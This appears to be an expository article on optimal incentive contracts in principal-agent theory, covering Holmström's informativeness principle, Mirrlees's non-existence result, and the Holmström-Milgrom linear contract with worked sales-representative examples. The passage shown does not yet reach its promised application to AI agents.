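# Optimal incentive contracts in multi-period delegation, and their application to AI agents

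## The delegation problem and the one-period contract

In a principal-agent relationship, as economists use the term, one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and receives the result. The difficulty is usually hidden action, also called moral hazard. The agent's choices affect the result, but the principal cannot see those choices and so cannot pay for them directly. The principal can instead offer a contract, a rule fixed in advance that bases pay on observed performance. The theory of incentive contracts studies which rule is best. Economists worked out its basic form for a one-time task in the 1970s and extended it to work over many periods in the 1980s. Bengt Holmström, a Finnish economist who played a large part in both steps, shared the 2016 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Oliver Hart. Economists developed the theory with employees, managers and insurance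 customers in mind, but the same question arises when a client gives an AI system a long series of tasks.

Suppose a pump manufacturer hires a sales representative for a distant region. The manufacturer sees the orders but not whether she spent the week visiting customers or stayed at home. It can't reliably infer her effort from the orders, because luck affects them too. A fixed salary gives her no financial reason to make an extra visit. A commission does, but it also makes her income depend on the weather and competitors' prices.

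### The principal's problem

The manufacturer offers a contract, which the representative accepts or declines. If she accepts, she chooses how much effort to make. Her effort and chance determine the result, which both sides observe before they settle payment. When they sign, they have the same relevant information and agree on how likely each result is for each level of effort. A court must be able to verify the result, because otherwise the contract could not be enforced.

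Write e for effort, ε for everything outside the agent's control, and x = e + ε for the result in money. The contract pays s(x) when the result is x. The agent values money through a utility function u and dislikes effort by an amount C(e). The principal cares only about the average of what is left after pay. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his prize lecture, treats the principal as choosing a pay rule and an intended effort together, so as to

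- maximise E[x − s(x)], the expected result minus expected pay, subject to two constraints:
- participation: E[u(s(x))] − C(e) must be at least U₀, the utility that the agent could get elsewhere;
- incentive compatibility: given the pay rule, no other effort e′ may leave the agent better off than the intended effort e.

The participation constraint holds with equality at the best contract. If the principal were paying more than necessary, he could lower the agent's utility by the same amount at every result without changing her choice of effort. The principal must therefore compensate the agent for both her effort and the risk she bears.

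In some cases, the principal loses nothing by being unable to observe the agent's action. If there is no noise, the result reveals the effort, and the principal can pay a set wage for the right result and nothing otherwise. If the agent does not mind risk and has enough money, the principal can sell her the job for a fixed fee. She then keeps everything she brings in, so she chooses the efficient amount of effort. Economists call the outcome in both cases the first best. Hidden action becomes a problem when the result is noisy and the agent dislikes risk.

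### What risk costs

To quantify that dislike, economists often assume constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. The agent's utility from an amount of money m is −exp(−rm), where r measures her aversion to risk. Under these preferences, her wealth does not affect whether she accepts a given gamble. The cost of effort is measured in money, so m is pay minus C(e).

The certainty equivalent of an uncertain payment is the sure sum that the agent values as much as the payment. For CARA preferences and a normally distributed payment it has a very convenient form, which Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, for his course at MIT, uses throughout:

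certainty equivalent = mean − (r/2) × variance.

The formula follows from the standard fact that if m is normally distributed with mean M and variance V, the average of exp(−rm) is exp(−rM + r²V/2). A sure payment of M − rV/2 gives the same value. Any cost of effort is also subtracted from this amount.

Suppose the representative's r is 0.0001 per dollar, and a commission plan pays her $50,000 on average with a standard deviation of $10,000. The variance is 100 million, and half of r times the variance is $5,000, so the plan is worth as much to her as a sure $45,000. If a rival offers her a sure $45,000 for the same effort, the manufacturer must pay $50,000 on average to keep her on commission. The extra $5,000 only compensates her for the risk, so she is no better off than in the safe job. It is also a loss to the two of them together, because the manufacturer, being richer or better diversified,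 could have carried the same risk at no cost. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance, which raises the loss to $20,000.

The contract involves a trade-off between risk and incentives. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, places the efficient contract between a constant wage, which insures the agent fully but gives her no incentive, and selling her the job, which gives her the full incentive but no insurance.

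There is good evidence that pay can affect effort, as the theory assumes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) cites Edward Lazear's study of a company that fitted car windscreens and switched from fixed pay to piece rates. Output per worker rose by 44 percent. About half of the gain came from the average worker producing more, and the rest came from more productive people choosing to work there.

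### Pay as inference

Which pay rule strikes the balance best? The answer is easiest to see when there are only two levels of effort, high (H) and low (L), and the principal wants the high one. Let f_H(x) and f_L(x) be the probability of the result x under each. (For this part the theory goes back to the general utility function u, with the cost of effort subtracted separately.)

Now raise the agent's utility by one small unit at a single result x. This costs the principal 1/u′(s(x)) dollars each time x occurs, so the average cost is f_H(x)/u′(s(x)). The change makes the contract more attractive, in proportion to f_H(x). It also strengthens the incentive to work hard, but only in proportion to f_H(x) − f_L(x), because an agent who slacked would sometimes collect the raise too. At the best contract the cost of the raise just equals its worth. If λ is the value of relaxing the participation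 constraint by one unit and μ the value of relaxing the incentive constraint, dividing through by f_H(x) gives

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(x)/f_H(x)].

The left side rises with pay, since an extra dollar means less to someone who already has many. On the right, only the likelihood ratio f_L(x)/f_H(x) varies with the result. It measures how probable the result is under low effort compared with high effort. The agent gets more than the flat wage she would receive if she needed no incentive to work hard when the result is more typical of high effort, and less when it is more typical of low effort. Her pay differs more from that wage when the result is stronger evidence of either effort level.

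It is odd, as Holmström remarks, that pay should depend on evidence of effort, because the principal has nothing to infer. She designed the contract so that the agent would work hard, and she knows that the agent did. Pay must still depend on the evidence because the agent considers the pay rule before choosing how hard to work. Stole (1993) points out in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* that once the agent has worked, the remaining risk in the agent's pay serves no purpose, and both sides would gain by replacing the contract with a safe wage. An agent who expected that would not have worked hard, so the principal must be able to commit to the original terms.

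The same formula settles what a contract should depend on. Suppose the principal can also observe some second signal y. Replace f(x) with the joint probability of x and y, and pay should vary with y exactly when the likelihood ratio does. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the general result, now known as the informativeness principle: a signal has value in the contract if and only if it adds information about effort beyond what the result already gives. In symbols, y is useless when the joint probability splits as

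f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) × h(y | x),

so that, once x is known, effort has no further bearing on y. Steven Shavell, working independently, proved that informative signals have value, though not the converse.

A signal can belong in the contract even if the agent has no control over it. Our representative can't influence orders in the neighbouring region, but they help to show whether it was a poor year for pumps, and so whether her own poor sales are her fault. Holmström's 1979 example is a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time. If the machine can also fail through a component that he does not look after, it is useful to find out which part broke. For the same running time, he should be paid more if that component caused the failure. The principle can also exclude a variable, as in insurance. When a householder's care affects the chance of a break-in but not the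 size of the loss, the size provides no information about care, and the best policy charges a fixed deductible and covers the rest.

Noise alone is never a reason to leave a signal out of a contract. Even when a measure is very unreliable, the contract can give it a small enough weight that the added risk is negligible compared with the gain in incentive. Holmström concluded that even casual supervision can benefit both parties.

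The principle establishes only that a free informative signal has some value, not how much, and in practice somebody has to collect the signal. It also assumes that the principal can choose any pay rule. Holmström's 1979 paper notes that a principal confined to a simple family of contracts, such as linear ones, may gain nothing from an informative signal.

### The puzzle

The one-period model makes clear what should go into a contract, but it is almost no help in choosing the contract's shape, because the shape depends on the likelihood ratio, which can take many forms. In the repairman example, with a particular square-root utility function and convenient numbers, the best pay for a running time x is (x/2 + 1/4)², which rises more and more steeply as x increases. Small changes to these assumptions produce pay rules that flatten out or have two peaks.

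Pay need not rise with the result. Stole gives a case with three possible results. High effort leads to the low, middle and high results with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and low effort with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The middle result is four times as likely after low effort as after high effort, while the low result is only 1.25 times as likely. The best contract therefore pays least for the middle result. An agent with the middle result would then throw away some output, if he could do so secretly, to be paid for the low result instead, which is one reason nobody writes such a contract.

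The most troubling case is also the most ordinary one, in which the result is normally distributed around a mean set by the agent's effort. James Mirrlees studied it in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees 1999), which he completed in 1975. As the result x falls, f_L(x)/f_H(x) grows without limit, so the right side of the formula is negative for bad enough results. The left side is always positive, so no pay rule can satisfy the equation. The reason is that no best contract exists, because for any contract there is a better one.

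Under the better contracts, the principal pays a fixed wage unless the result falls below some very low cut-off, and imposes a severe penalty if it does. The table shows the arithmetic for an agent whose slacking would lower the expected result by one standard deviation. The last two columns are in units of utility, where 1 is the utility she loses by making the extra effort.

| Cut-off, in standard deviations below the expected result | Chance of penalty if she works | Chance of penalty if she slacks | Penalty needed to make her work | Average loss if she works |
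|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 760 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 32,000 | 0.01 |

Each time the principal lowers the threshold for the penalty, the penalty becomes rarer and harsher. A result that low is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so an agent who works becomes less and less likely to be penalised relative to one who slacks. The principal has to raise wages to compensate the working agent for her average loss from the penalty, but that loss shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the agent works as hard as the principal wants for a nearly certain wage, and the trade-off between risk and incentives that the model was meant to explain disappears.

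The scheme requires unlimited penalties, so the agent's utility function must have no floor. (The abstract of the published paper refers to "bounded" utility, but Holmström explains that utility must be unbounded below.) Assuming CARA utility does not remove the problem, because CARA utility has no floor either. Real penalties are limited, since nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own, and the Academy notes that legal contracts in modern societies do not look like this. The principal must also know the exact probability of events that she will almost never see, and in practice nobody has that knowledge.

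Real contracts are much simpler. Estate agents and salespeople commonly earn an uncapped commission, and many executives get a bonus that rises linearly between a floor and a cap. The basic model cannot account for this. Piece rates are used in trades whose results have nothing statistical in common, so similar likelihood ratios cannot explain them. Gibbons summarizes the research after Mirrlees by calling the optimal contract "extremely sensitive" to the details of preferences and noise, and linear only under very special assumptions.

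Holmström thought it illegitimate to assume linear pay from the start just because it is simple and common. A result with a bell-shaped error is a natural example, so if the theory gives an absurd answer there, he reasoned, at least one of its assumptions must be wrong. He blamed a mismatch in the choices the model allows. The principal can set a separate payment for every possible result, while the agent chooses her effort only once, without knowing how things are going. A real sales representative watches her orders come in and adjusts her effort. In 1987, Holmström and Paul Milgrom let the agent adjust in this way and found that, under certain conditions, the best contract is linear.

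## Repeated tasks: why pay depends only on running totals

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, treated the work as a series of periods, each with its own result, so that the agent could adjust her effort as results came in. They found that the best contract for the whole series pays a fixed sum plus a set amount for each result, depending on its kind. The principal therefore needs to know only how often each kind of result occurred.

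### The model

The work lasts T periods, and each period ends in one of N kinds of event, which both sides observe. The representative's week might end with or without an order, which makes two kinds, or three if small and large orders count separately. In each period the agent chooses the probabilities of the events, p = (p_1, …, p_N), at a cost C(p). This describes effort indirectly. In the ordinary case, working harder shifts probability from "no order" to "order", and a larger shift costs more. Choosing the probabilities also gives the agent about as many ways to act as the principal has events to reward, which removes the mismatch that Holmström blamed for the strange contracts of the one-period model.

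The other assumptions are:

- The agent sees each event before she chooses again. The principal sees the events but never the choices.
- The probabilities in a period depend only on what the agent does in that period, and the cost function stays the same throughout.
- The principal pays once, after the last period, and can make the payment S depend on the entire sequence of events.
- The agent has CARA preferences, and the cost of her effort is a sum of money. Her utility is −exp(−r(S − K)), where K is the total cost of her effort over all T periods.
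- The principal cares only about average profit, and an event of kind i brings in π_i before pay. (The result also holds for a principal with CARA preferences.)

These assumptions let the principal choose from many possible contracts. If each week produces one of three kinds of event, a year-long contract could set a different payment for each of the 3⁵² possible sequences, or about 6 × 10²⁴.

### What a fixed sum does

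Start with a single period, in which the contract pays s_i after event i. Suppose the principal adds the same sum k to every payment. The agent's expected utility from choosing p becomes

−Σ p_i exp(−r(s_i + k − C(p))) = exp(−rk) × [−Σ p_i exp(−r(s_i − C(p)))].

The factor exp(−rk) is positive and the same for every p, so the agent's best choice doesn't change. Her certainty equivalent rises by exactly k. The principal's average cost also rises by k whatever the agent does, so the principal still wants the same p. If the agent's outside option improves by some amount, the principal adds that amount to every payment and changes nothing else.

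This step uses both CARA utility and the assumption that effort costs money. Hemmer (2017) points out in *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* that when the cost of effort is instead subtracted from utility, the best action generally depends on the agent's wealth.

### Working back from the last period

Take any contract S for the whole job, suppose only the last period remains, and let h be the events so far. Under CARA, the cost of the agent's past effort only multiplies her utility by a constant, so it doesn't affect her next choice. The N payments she could receive, S(h, 1) to S(h, N), form a one-period contract. Let W(h) be her certainty equivalent for this contract, net of the cost of the effort she will choose.

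Subtract W(h) from each of the N payments and call what remains s(i | h), so that

S(h, i) = W(h) + s(i | h).

Subtracting a fixed sum does not change the agent's choices, so the payments s(i | h) form a one-period contract that is worth zero to her and under which she makes the same choices as before.

Go back one more period, and let g stand for the events before it. The agent knows that if event j happens next, her position will be as good as a sure payment of W(g, j). She therefore faces another one-period contract, with W(g, 1) to W(g, N) as its payments. It too splits into a certainty equivalent, W(g), and a one-period contract worth zero. Repeating the step all the way to the start gives

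S = W_0 + s(i_1) + s(i_2 | h_1) + … + s(i_T | h_{T−1}),

where i_t is the event in period t, h_t is the list of the first t events, and W_0 is what the whole contract is worth to the agent when she signs it.

The argument so far applies to any contract, good or bad. Every contract is a fixed sum plus a chain of one-period contracts, each worth zero to the agent when she faces it. For example, a bonus for reaching a sales quota is a chain in which the incentive is strong while the quota is within reach and disappears once she has met it or no longer can.

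Suppose the agent's outside option is worth zero, so the principal sets W_0 to zero. Let V* be the largest average profit, after pay, that the principal could make in one period from an agent with that outside option. Each link in the chain is a one-period contract worth zero to the agent, so it brings in at most V* on average, whatever has happened before, and the whole contract brings in at most T × V*. The principal can reach this maximum by using the best one-period contract, with payments s*_1 to s*_N, in every period. The agent then faces the same problem each time and solves it in the same way.

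Adding up the periods gives total pay of

S = s*_1 A_1 + s*_2 A_2 + … + s*_N A_N,

where A_i is the number of times that event i occurred. Holmström and Milgrom call these running totals accounts. Each extra event of a given kind adds the same amount to pay, no matter when it happens or what came before it. For the year of weekly results, three numbers replace the 6 × 10²⁴ possible payments, and three would still be enough for a job that lasted ten years.

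### Ten tasks

Suppose the representative bids for ten orders, one after another. Preparing a bid properly costs her 0.2 and raises her chance of winning the order from 0.4 to 0.8. Her risk aversion r is 1, and her outside option is worth 0. If the unit of money is $10,000, this r is the same as the 0.0001 per dollar in the commission example, and preparing a bid properly costs her $2,000. She has only two choices per task here, but the proof works for any set of choices because it doesn't depend on their details.

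The principal therefore only has to solve the problem for one bid. With CARA utility, a certainty equivalent of 0 means an expected utility of −1. Write y for exp(−pay for a success) and z for exp(−pay for a failure). If she works and is just willing to accept the contract, exp(0.2) × (0.8y + 0.2z) = 1, or

0.8y + 0.2z = exp(−0.2) = 0.819.

If slacking is exactly as good for her as working,

0.4y + 0.6z = 1.

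At the best contract both conditions hold with equality. The participation constraint does, as in any one-period contract. The other condition does because if she strictly preferred working, the gap between the two payments would be wider than necessary, exposing her to unnecessary risk. Doubling the second equation and subtracting the first gives z = 1.181, and then y = 0.728. Taking logarithms, the pay is 0.317 for a success and −0.167 for a failure. In dollars, she receives about $3,170 for each order she wins and pays about $1,670 for each one she loses.

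Her average pay is 0.221 per bid, of which 0.2 covers her effort and about 0.021 is the risk premium. The formula for normally distributed pay, half of r times the variance, gives 0.019, which is close even though her pay takes only two values. A gap of 0.6 between success and failure would also make her work, but her average pay would have to rise to 0.232.

The risk premium also affects whether the manufacturer should want her to make the effort. Her effort raises the chance of an order by 0.4 and costs the manufacturer 0.221, so it is worthwhile if an order is worth more than about 0.55. If the manufacturer could see her effort, it would pay her 0.2 and want her to work whenever an order was worth more than 0.5. When an order is worth between 0.5 and about 0.55, the manufacturer gives up her effort because it can't see whether she works.

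Over ten bids with k successes, the total is

S = 0.317k − 0.167(10 − k) = −1.67 + 0.484k.

| Successes | Chance if she works on every bid | Pay | Pay minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 3.17 | 1.17 |
| 9 | 27% | 2.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 30% | 2.21 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 20% | 1.72 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 9% | 1.24 | −0.76 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 0.27 or less | −1.73 or less |

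Even if she works on every bid, about a third of the time she ends up worse off than if she had taken her outside option. With three successes or fewer, she owes the manufacturer money, which the model assumes she can pay.

The incentive costs the same per task however long the job is. The risk premium for ten bids is 0.205, ten times the premium for one bid, and the premium for a thousand bids would be a thousand times that for one. Although her pay varies less as a share of its average over a long job, her premium depends roughly on the variance, and the variances of independent tasks add up.

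Past results don't change her incentive either. After four failures, counting the cost of her effort, she is 1.47 down, which multiplies her utility by exp(1.47), or 4.3. Her expected utility is then −4.3 whether she works or slacks on the fifth bid. After four successes she is 0.47 up, and it is −0.63 either way. In both cases she is indifferent, as she was at the start, and a tiny increase in the reward for success would make her strictly prefer to work.

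### Why the order of events does not matter

Holmström argues that pay can ignore the order of successes and failures because the principal wants the same action in every period, and the order adds no useful information for that purpose. This answers an objection based on the informativeness principle, which implies that pay should depend on any signal that adds information about effort. Seven successes followed by three failures, for example, look like the record of someone who stopped trying.

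In the example, a particular sequence with k successes has probability 0.8^k × 0.2^(10−k) if the representative works on every bid, and 0.4^k × 0.6^(10−k) if she always slacks. The likelihood ratio of slacking to working is 0.5^k × 3^(10−k), which depends on k but not on the order of the successes. In Stole's account, the contract has to deter the agent from switching to a different constant action, and the totals contain all the evidence about such a switch.

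The payments for each bid already make slacking on that bid no better than working, so an agent also gains nothing by slacking on just the last three bids. The results of other bids provide no further evidence of whether the agent slacked on a particular bid, because each result depends only on the effort put into that bid.

The likelihood ratio explains why the principal can rely on the number of successes, k, but pay is linear in k because the representative can reconsider her effort before every bid. If she had to choose one level of effort in advance for all ten bids, the principal would still look only at k, but would put the ratio into a curved pay rule like those of the one-period model.

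### Linear in accounts, linear in profit

The theorem establishes that pay is linear in the accounts, which count events regardless of how much money each one brings in. This is weaker than the claim that pay should be a constant share of profit, which is how the theorem is often read.

Suppose, for example, that half of the orders the representative wins are large, worth twice as much as the small ones, and that her effort does not affect their size. The size of an order then provides no information about her effort, just like the size of the loss in a burglary, so she should receive 0.317 for a success of either kind. Two small orders earn her 0.635. One large order and one failure bring the manufacturer the same revenue but earn her only 0.151. She would therefore like to book a large order as two small ones, but the model rules this out by assuming that the principal sees each event as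 it happened.

Hellwig and Schmidt (2001), in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*, make the general point with the formula for the one-period payments. Suppose the agent can adjust every probability freely and the principal wants her to choose some p in which every event has a positive chance. Let C_i be the marginal cost to her of raising the probability of event i, and let d_i = C_i − Σ p_j C_j be the difference between that cost and the average. If her outside option is worth zero, the payments must be

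s_i = C(p) − (1/r) ln(1 − r d_i).

When r d_i is small, this is approximately

s_i ≈ C(p) + d_i + (r/2) d_i².

The first term repays her for her effort. The second is the incentive, which averages zero and pays her more for events that are costly to make more likely. The third compensates her for the risk that the incentive creates, and averages r/2 times the variance of d_i.

Once p is fixed, the formula determines all N payments, because the agent's choice of p imposes N − 1 conditions on them and the participation constraint supplies the last. The profits π_i help to determine which p the principal wants, but they do not appear in the formula. Given p, the payments depend only on the agent's costs and her aversion to risk, so there is no general reason why two periods with a profit of 1 each should earn her the same as one period with 0 and one with 2.

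With only two kinds of event, pay is linear in profit as well as in the accounts. If a success brings in π_S and a failure π_F, total profit over T periods with k successes is π_F × T + (π_S − π_F) × k. Pay is also linear in k. In the ten-bid example, if an order is worth 1 and a failed bid brings in nothing, the contract amounts to a commission of 48.4 percent and a fixed charge of 1.67. If an order is worth 2, the commission falls to 24.2 percent, because a difference in pay of 0.484 between a won and a failed bid is still enough to make her work.

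With three or more kinds of event, pay is linear in profit only if the payments s*_i lie on a straight line when plotted against the profits π_i. Showing the principal only profit figures does not by itself change this. As Hellwig and Schmidt note, a principal who sees the running total of profit can subtract last period's total from this period's, work out which event occurred, and pay for it as before. Even the final total can be enough. In their example, the possible profits are −1, 1 and 1/e (about 0.368). Since 1/e is irrational, no nonzero whole-number multiple of it is a whole number, so an exact final total reveals how often each result occurred.

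Holmström and Milgrom derived a contract that is linear in profit when there are many kinds of result. They assumed that the agent can adjust her effort continuously and that the principal observes only total profit.

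## Continuous effort: the linear contract and its formula

In the ten-bid example, the representative reconsidered her effort before each bid. Holmström and Milgrom also studied what happens when the periods become so short that the agent adjusts her effort continuously. The best contract then pays a fixed sum plus a constant share b of output, and b has a simple formula:

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

Here r is the agent's risk aversion, c measures how quickly extra effort becomes costly to her, and σ² is the variance of the noise in output per unit of time.

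### Output as drift and noise

We can divide the representative's year into m short periods. In each period, her cumulative output, X, moves up or down by σ/√m. If she makes no effort, the two moves are equally likely. Effort at rate e raises the chance of an upward move to 1/2 + e/(2σ√m), so each period adds e/m to output on average and the whole year adds e.

Suppose σ² and e are both 0.5. With 100 periods, each step is 0.071 and her output has a 53.5 percent chance of moving up. With 10,000 periods, each step is 0.0071 and the chance is 50.35 percent. In both cases her year-end output averages 0.5, with a variance very close to 0.5.

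Hellwig and Schmidt point out that a count of events can never fall, so X has to measure results against some norm. A downward step means that her results in that period fell short of the norm, not that she lost an order she had already won.

As the number of periods grows, the random part of her output approaches what mathematicians call Brownian motion. It moves without jumps, and its changes over separate intervals are independent of each other. Over an interval of length t, the change is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²t. Effort adds a steady upward push, called drift. In symbols,

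dX = e dt + σ dB,

where dX is the change in output over a very short time dt, and B is a Brownian motion with a variance of 1 per unit of time.

The principal may watch the whole path of X, but this does not reveal the agent's effort. Over a hundredth of a year, effort of 0.5 adds 0.005 to output, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.071, about 14 times as much. Over a ten-thousandth of a year, the ratio is about 140.

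The other assumptions carry over from the model with separate periods. Effort at rate e costs the agent ce²/2 in money per unit of time. She can change the drift but not σ.

### What the agent has at stake

As in the proof for separate periods, we can split every contract into a fixed sum and a chain of one-period contracts. Let W_t be the agent's certainty equivalent, at time t, of her final pay minus the cost of her remaining effort. When output is higher than expected, W_t usually rises because she can expect more pay. Let b_t be the rise in W_t per unit of unexpected output, which is the agent's stake in her output at time t.

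Her stake determines her effort. If she is working at rate e, a small increase in effort over a short time dt raises W_t by b_t dt per unit and costs her ce dt per unit. She increases her effort until the two are equal, so e_t = b_t/c.

Over the same short time, she spends ce_t²/2 × dt on effort. She also bears a risk with variance b_t²σ² dt, which is as bad for her as losing r/2 times that amount. Since W_t is the sure sum she values as much as her whole position, it must rise on average by just enough to make up for both. At the end of the contract W equals her pay, S. Adding up all the changes from start to finish gives

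S = W_0 + ∫ (c/2)e_t² dt + ∫ b_t(dX_t − e_t dt) + ∫ (r/2)b_t²σ² dt.

The three integrals are her repayment for effort, the incentive, and the compensation for risk, as in the approximate formula for separate periods. In that formula, the compensation for risk depended on which event occurred. Hellwig and Schmidt show that over many very short periods the differences between events average out, so the compensation is a fixed amount for a given path of stakes.

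Every contract in the model can take this form, even a complicated one such as a bonus for reaching a sales quota, so the principal does not have to compare every possible rule that turns a path of output into a payment. *Principal-Multiagents problem under equivalent changes of measure* (Hernández-Santibáñez, 2022) describes the problem as controlling the agent's certainty equivalent by deciding how it should move with output. *Dynamic programming approach to Principal-Agent problems* (Cvitanić, Possamaï and Touzi, 2017) extended this approach to much more general preferences and proved that, under some technical conditions, a principal who considers only contracts of this kind can do as well as one who considers all contracts.

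The condition e_t = b_t/c comes from comparing the agent's effort with slightly higher or lower effort, so it does not by itself rule out a gain from a large change, which is possible in one-period models. Holmström and Milgrom had shown that pay must have the form above for the agent to choose a given path of effort. Sung and Schättler (1994), in *The first-order approach to the continuous-time principal-agent problem with exponential utility*, showed the converse, that an agent with such a contract will choose that path if the cost of effort is convex, meaning that each extra unit costs at least as much as the last. At each moment she maximises b_t e − ce²/2, which has only one peak, so an effort level that no small change improves is the best one overall.

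Sung and Schättler also allowed for more general output processes than Holmström and Milgrom did. This work gave the general structure of optimal contracts and the conditions under which a contract produces the intended effort, according to *A General Model for Continuous Time Principal-Agent Problem Under Hidden Action* (Sung, Zhang and Zhu, 2026).

### Why the best stake is constant

The incentive part of pay averages zero, so the principal's average profit is the average of

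∫ [e_t − (c/2)e_t² − (r/2)b_t²σ²] dt − W_0.

The agent's outside option fixes W_0. Substituting e_t = b_t/c turns the expression in brackets into

b_t/c − b_t²/(2c) − (r/2)σ²b_t².

This depends only on the stake, not on the date, the agent's output so far or the pay she has built up, so the same b is best at every moment and after every history.

CARA preferences matter because they keep past results from changing the agent's attitude to risk. The environment must also be stationary, meaning that c and σ² stay constant. If the noise were greater in winter, for example, the best stake would be lower then.

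With a constant stake, the agent's effort is constant too, and the formula for pay becomes

S = a + bX_1,

where X_1 is output at the end of the year and a collects all the fixed amounts. The principal could have based pay on the whole path of output but needs only its final value.

Varying the stake over time can be very costly. Suppose r is 2, c is 1 and σ² is 0.5, so the expression in brackets is b − b². A constant stake of 0.5 yields 0.25 over the year. A stake of 0 for six months and 1 for the other six produces the same total effort but yields nothing, because the cost of effort and the cost of risk both rise with the square of the stake.

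### The equivalent one-period problem

When the agent's effort is constant, her final output is normally distributed with mean e and variance σ². Holmström remarks that this is the one-period case in which Mirrlees found that no best contract exists, except that the principal now chooses only among linear contracts. Economists can therefore solve the continuous problem as a one-period problem restricted to linear contracts.

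In the 1985 working paper, Holmström and Milgrom called this an "ad hoc principle" and thought its applications were promising. Many economists have since used the model, and EconPapers lists more than 1,100 citations of the published article.

Despite the shortcut, Mirrlees's rare, severe penalties still do better than linear contracts in a true one-period problem. They work less well in the continuous problem because the agent watches her output accumulate. After a few good months, she would know that the penalty had become very unlikely and would work less.

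### Deriving the slope

In the one-period version, the agent receives a + bx for output x. Her certainty equivalent is

a + be − (c/2)e² − (r/2)b²σ²,

and she chooses e = b/c. The principal keeps (1 − b)e − a on average. The fixed sum a only moves money from one to the other, so the best slope is the one that maximises their combined surplus:

b/c − b²/(2c) − (r/2)σ²b².

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

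(1 − b)/c = rσ²b.

The left side is the benefit of a slightly steeper contract. Effort rises by 1/c for each unit of slope, and an extra unit of effort brings in 1 but costs the agent b, since she works until the marginal cost of effort equals the slope. The right side is the extra cost of risk. Solving for b gives b = 1/(1 + rcσ²). The principal then sets a so that the agent is just willing to accept.

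If either r or σ² is zero, risk costs nothing and b is 1. As either one grows, b falls towards zero.

A principal should offer weaker incentives to an agent who finds extra effort more costly (a higher c). Her effort rises by 1/c for each unit increase in the slope, so when c is high, a steeper slope exposes her to just as much extra risk but produces little extra effort. Holmström gives the formula for any smooth cost function, with the second derivative of the cost in place of c.

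The slope b also measures how close the best linear contract comes to the first best. If the principal could observe effort, he would ask for e = 1/c, which gives a surplus of 1/(2c). Under the best linear contract, effort is b/c and the surplus is b/(2c). An optimal slope of 0.7 therefore yields 70 percent of both the first-best effort and the first-best surplus.

The length of the contract does not affect the slope, even though chance averages out to some extent over a longer contract. If the agent spreads a given total effort over ten years instead of one, the curvature of its cost falls to a tenth, while the variance of total output is ten times as large. The product rcσ² therefore does not change, provided that c and σ² refer to the same length of time.

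### A numerical example

With r = 2, c = 1 and σ² = 0.5, rcσ² is 1, so the best slope is 0.5. The table compares this slope with others.

| Slope | Effort and average output | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

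If the principal could observe effort, the agent would make an effort of 1 at a cost of 0.5 and bear no risk, for a surplus of 0.5. Hidden action reduces the surplus to 0.25. Of the 0.25 lost, 0.125 is the cost of risk and 0.125 is the net value of the effort the agent no longer makes.

A slope of 1, which amounts to selling the agent the job, also gets the ideal effort from her, but the risk then costs as much as the effort is worth, so the result is no better than not hiring her.

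If the agent's outside option is worth zero, the fixed sum in this example is also zero, so she receives half of her output. Her pay averages 0.25, which is just enough to compensate her for her effort and risk. Output at the end of the year is negative about 24 percent of the time, and she then owes the principal money.

The best slope falls sharply as the noise increases. It would be 0.83 if σ² were 0.1, with a surplus of 0.42, but 0.2 if σ² were 2, with a surplus of 0.1.

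In practice, a principal can only estimate r, c and σ², so the slope it chooses may be wrong. Small errors matter little, because the share of the surplus lost is the square of the proportional error in the slope. A slope that is 10 percent too high or too low loses 1 percent of the surplus, and a slope twice the optimal one loses all of it.

### A principal who dislikes risk

So far the principal has been indifferent to risk, and would pay a flat wage if he could observe effort. Suppose instead that he also has CARA preferences, with risk aversion r_P. Müller (1996), in *The First-Best Sharing Rule in the Continuous-Time Principal-Agent Model with Exponential Utility*, showed that the best contract is then linear in output even when effort is observable. Its slope is the principal's share of their total risk aversion:

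b = r_P/(r + r_P).

If r is 2 and r_P is 0.5, the agent bears 20 percent of the variation in output. She and the principal share the risk because both dislike it, not to motivate her, since the principal pays for her effort directly. A linear contract alone is therefore not evidence that the principal cannot observe her effort.

With hidden action, the contract has to share risk and provide an incentive at the same time. Adding the principal's own cost of risk, (r_P/2)(1 − b)²σ², to the earlier calculation gives

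b = (1 + r_P cσ²)/(1 + (r + r_P)cσ²).

In the example, the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.56 because the principal now wants to pass on some of the risk. If c is very large, the agent's effort hardly responds to pay, and the slope approaches Müller's.

### Several accounts

The agent may affect several running totals at once. In one of Holmström and Milgrom's interpretations, one account records revenue and another records costs, and the agent can work on either. Pay is again linear:

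S = a + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + … + b_N X_N,

where X_i now stands for the final value of account i. The slope on each account equals the agent's marginal cost of raising that account's drift.

Suppose the representative can raise revenue or save on costs. Each kind of effort costs her e²/2, separately from the other, and r is 2. The noise variance is 0.5 for revenue and only 0.1 for savings, and the two kinds of noise are independent. The formula applies to each account by itself, so she should receive 50 percent of the extra revenue and 83 percent of the savings. The combined surplus is 0.667. (The section on work with several parts takes up the harder case, in which effort on one task makes effort on another more costly.)

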